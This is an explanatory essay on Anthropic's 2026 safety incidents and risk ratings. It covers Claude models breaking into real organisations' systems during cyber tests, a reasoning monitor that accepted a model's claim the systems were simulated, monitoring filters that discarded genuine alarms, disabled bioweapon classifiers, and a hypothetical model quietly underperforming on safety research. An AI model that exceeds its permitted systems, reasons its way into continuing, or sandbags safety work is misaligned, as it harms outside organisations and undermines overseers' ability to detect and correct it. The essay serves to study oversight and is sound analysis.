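In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected.

Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff collecting material for outside investigators found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search is better evidence than the first because it covered more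 transcripts and because finding the four known incidents showed that it could detect incidents of that kind.

The January incident happened three months before Anthropic argued in April that it had seen no warning signs. The incident doesn't directly contradict that argument, because the model was pursuing its assigned task and not a hidden goal. But if nobody had noticed a model attacking a real organisation in one of the company's own routine tests, it is harder to be confident that anybody would have noticed something subtler. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection when he asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?" Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic learned of it only when trouble at OpenAI prompted a review.

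Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal the problem either. The first three incidents took place in six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those searched. An audit of 1,000 such runs chosen at random would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. But the behaviour was not rare in the circumstances that led to it. Anthropic later built a simulated test that the model could solve only by going outside the systems it had permission to use. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. Running that test twice on Mythos 5 would have had a 96% chance of exposing the problem, but Anthropic had never tried one like it. Its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still took such actions in about 30% of runs.

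At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did until that evidence became unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to reckless persistence with the task.

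In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the runs. As in many near misses, the good outcome may have been due to luck rather than a safety margin.

Anthropic thinks the incidents came from kinds of fault it already knew about, but that these can have much more serious consequences than it had believed. In each case a single copy of a model pursued its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign that the models cooperated with each other, had goals of their own or tried to escape oversight. It considers similar incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The tests also ran without the safeguards that come with its products, one of which would have blocked the three incidents it has studied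 in depth.

This is a fair reading of those runs, but it is less reassuring about what people might have missed elsewhere. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's explanation that the systems were simulated. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate. It has also extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of agents and asked outside testers to commit to stricter practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

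### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". A new report on 14 August raised the corresponding rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives the cybersecurity incidents as the reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic maintained in August that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff disagreed about the change. In a later document on its 5.1 models, Anthropic attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after the incidents. Mowshowitz, who praises the company for disclosing so much, would lean towards "medium". None of these ratings has a numerical definition, so it is hard to tell how far apart the views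 are.

The higher rating makes sense even though nobody has found a model with dangerous goals. Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% probability that a model has such goals, and thinks there is a 90% chance that use would have revealed them. After a clean record, the assessor's estimate falls to 0.1%. If the assessor then learns that failures can go unnoticed for months, and lowers the detection probability to 50%, the estimate becomes 0.5%, which is five times higher even though the record has not changed.

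Anthropic has measured some of its detection probabilities. As Mowshowitz describes the August report, one set of automated monitors flags suspicious activity inside the company, and a second stage filters out false alarms. People then review about 50 cases a week. In trials, the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but for two kinds of monitoring it also discarded most of the genuine cases. Some filtering is unavoidable because nobody could read all the alarms, but these losses make a week in which reviewers find nothing weaker evidence of no trouble than the first stage's performance suggests.

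Checking whether new models resemble old ones has also become harder. The August report covered an unreleased "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios quotes Anthropic as being less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in ability. Equal scores on a test that cannot distinguish two models are not evidence that the models are alike.

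### Filters that were not running

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block any that might help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors hired by outside firms to rate and improve the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this unscreened access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so no suspicious conversation could reach a reviewer.

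For those eleven months the chance of detecting misuse was practically zero, so there would have been no alerts whether there was no misuse or a great deal. The February report was written during this period and did not consider the contractors. Anthropic has since raised its February rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served both harmless and harmful purposes.

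This search made the absence of known misuse count as evidence. Exposure is best measured by the number of people, since one contractor's thousands of exchanges all depend on the same person's intentions. If the search would have caught every contractor who was seeking a weapon, the rule of three puts their share below about 1 in 17,000. If it would have caught only half of them, the limit is about 1 in 8,000. Even a share that small would allow several such people among 50,000 contractors, and Anthropic admits that someone planning an attack could probably have got hired. The discovery also made the company think it more likely that it has similar problems it does not know about.

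### Weaker work on safety research

The first danger on Anthropic's list in April was that a model might quietly do poor work on research meant to make AI safer, which could be very hard to see in any single piece of work. Suppose a developer gives a model hard coding tasks in two matched versions, one described as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. The model completes only 10% of the safety tasks but 16% of the capability tasks, and does not disclose that it is holding back.

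A monitor that checked one task at a time would probably miss this. The model fails at 84% of the tasks even when it has no reason to hold back, so one more failure on a safety task does not look unusual. If the tasks are independent, a monitor would have to compare results from about 500 tasks of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size with 95% confidence.

Mowshowitz expects that people would eventually catch a model that held back deliberately. He is less confident that they would catch weaker work caused by a lack of motivation. He thinks this already happens to some extent, but doubts that its effects are large enough to be a serious problem yet. In either case, a researcher who takes the results at face value can conclude that a promising safety method does not work.
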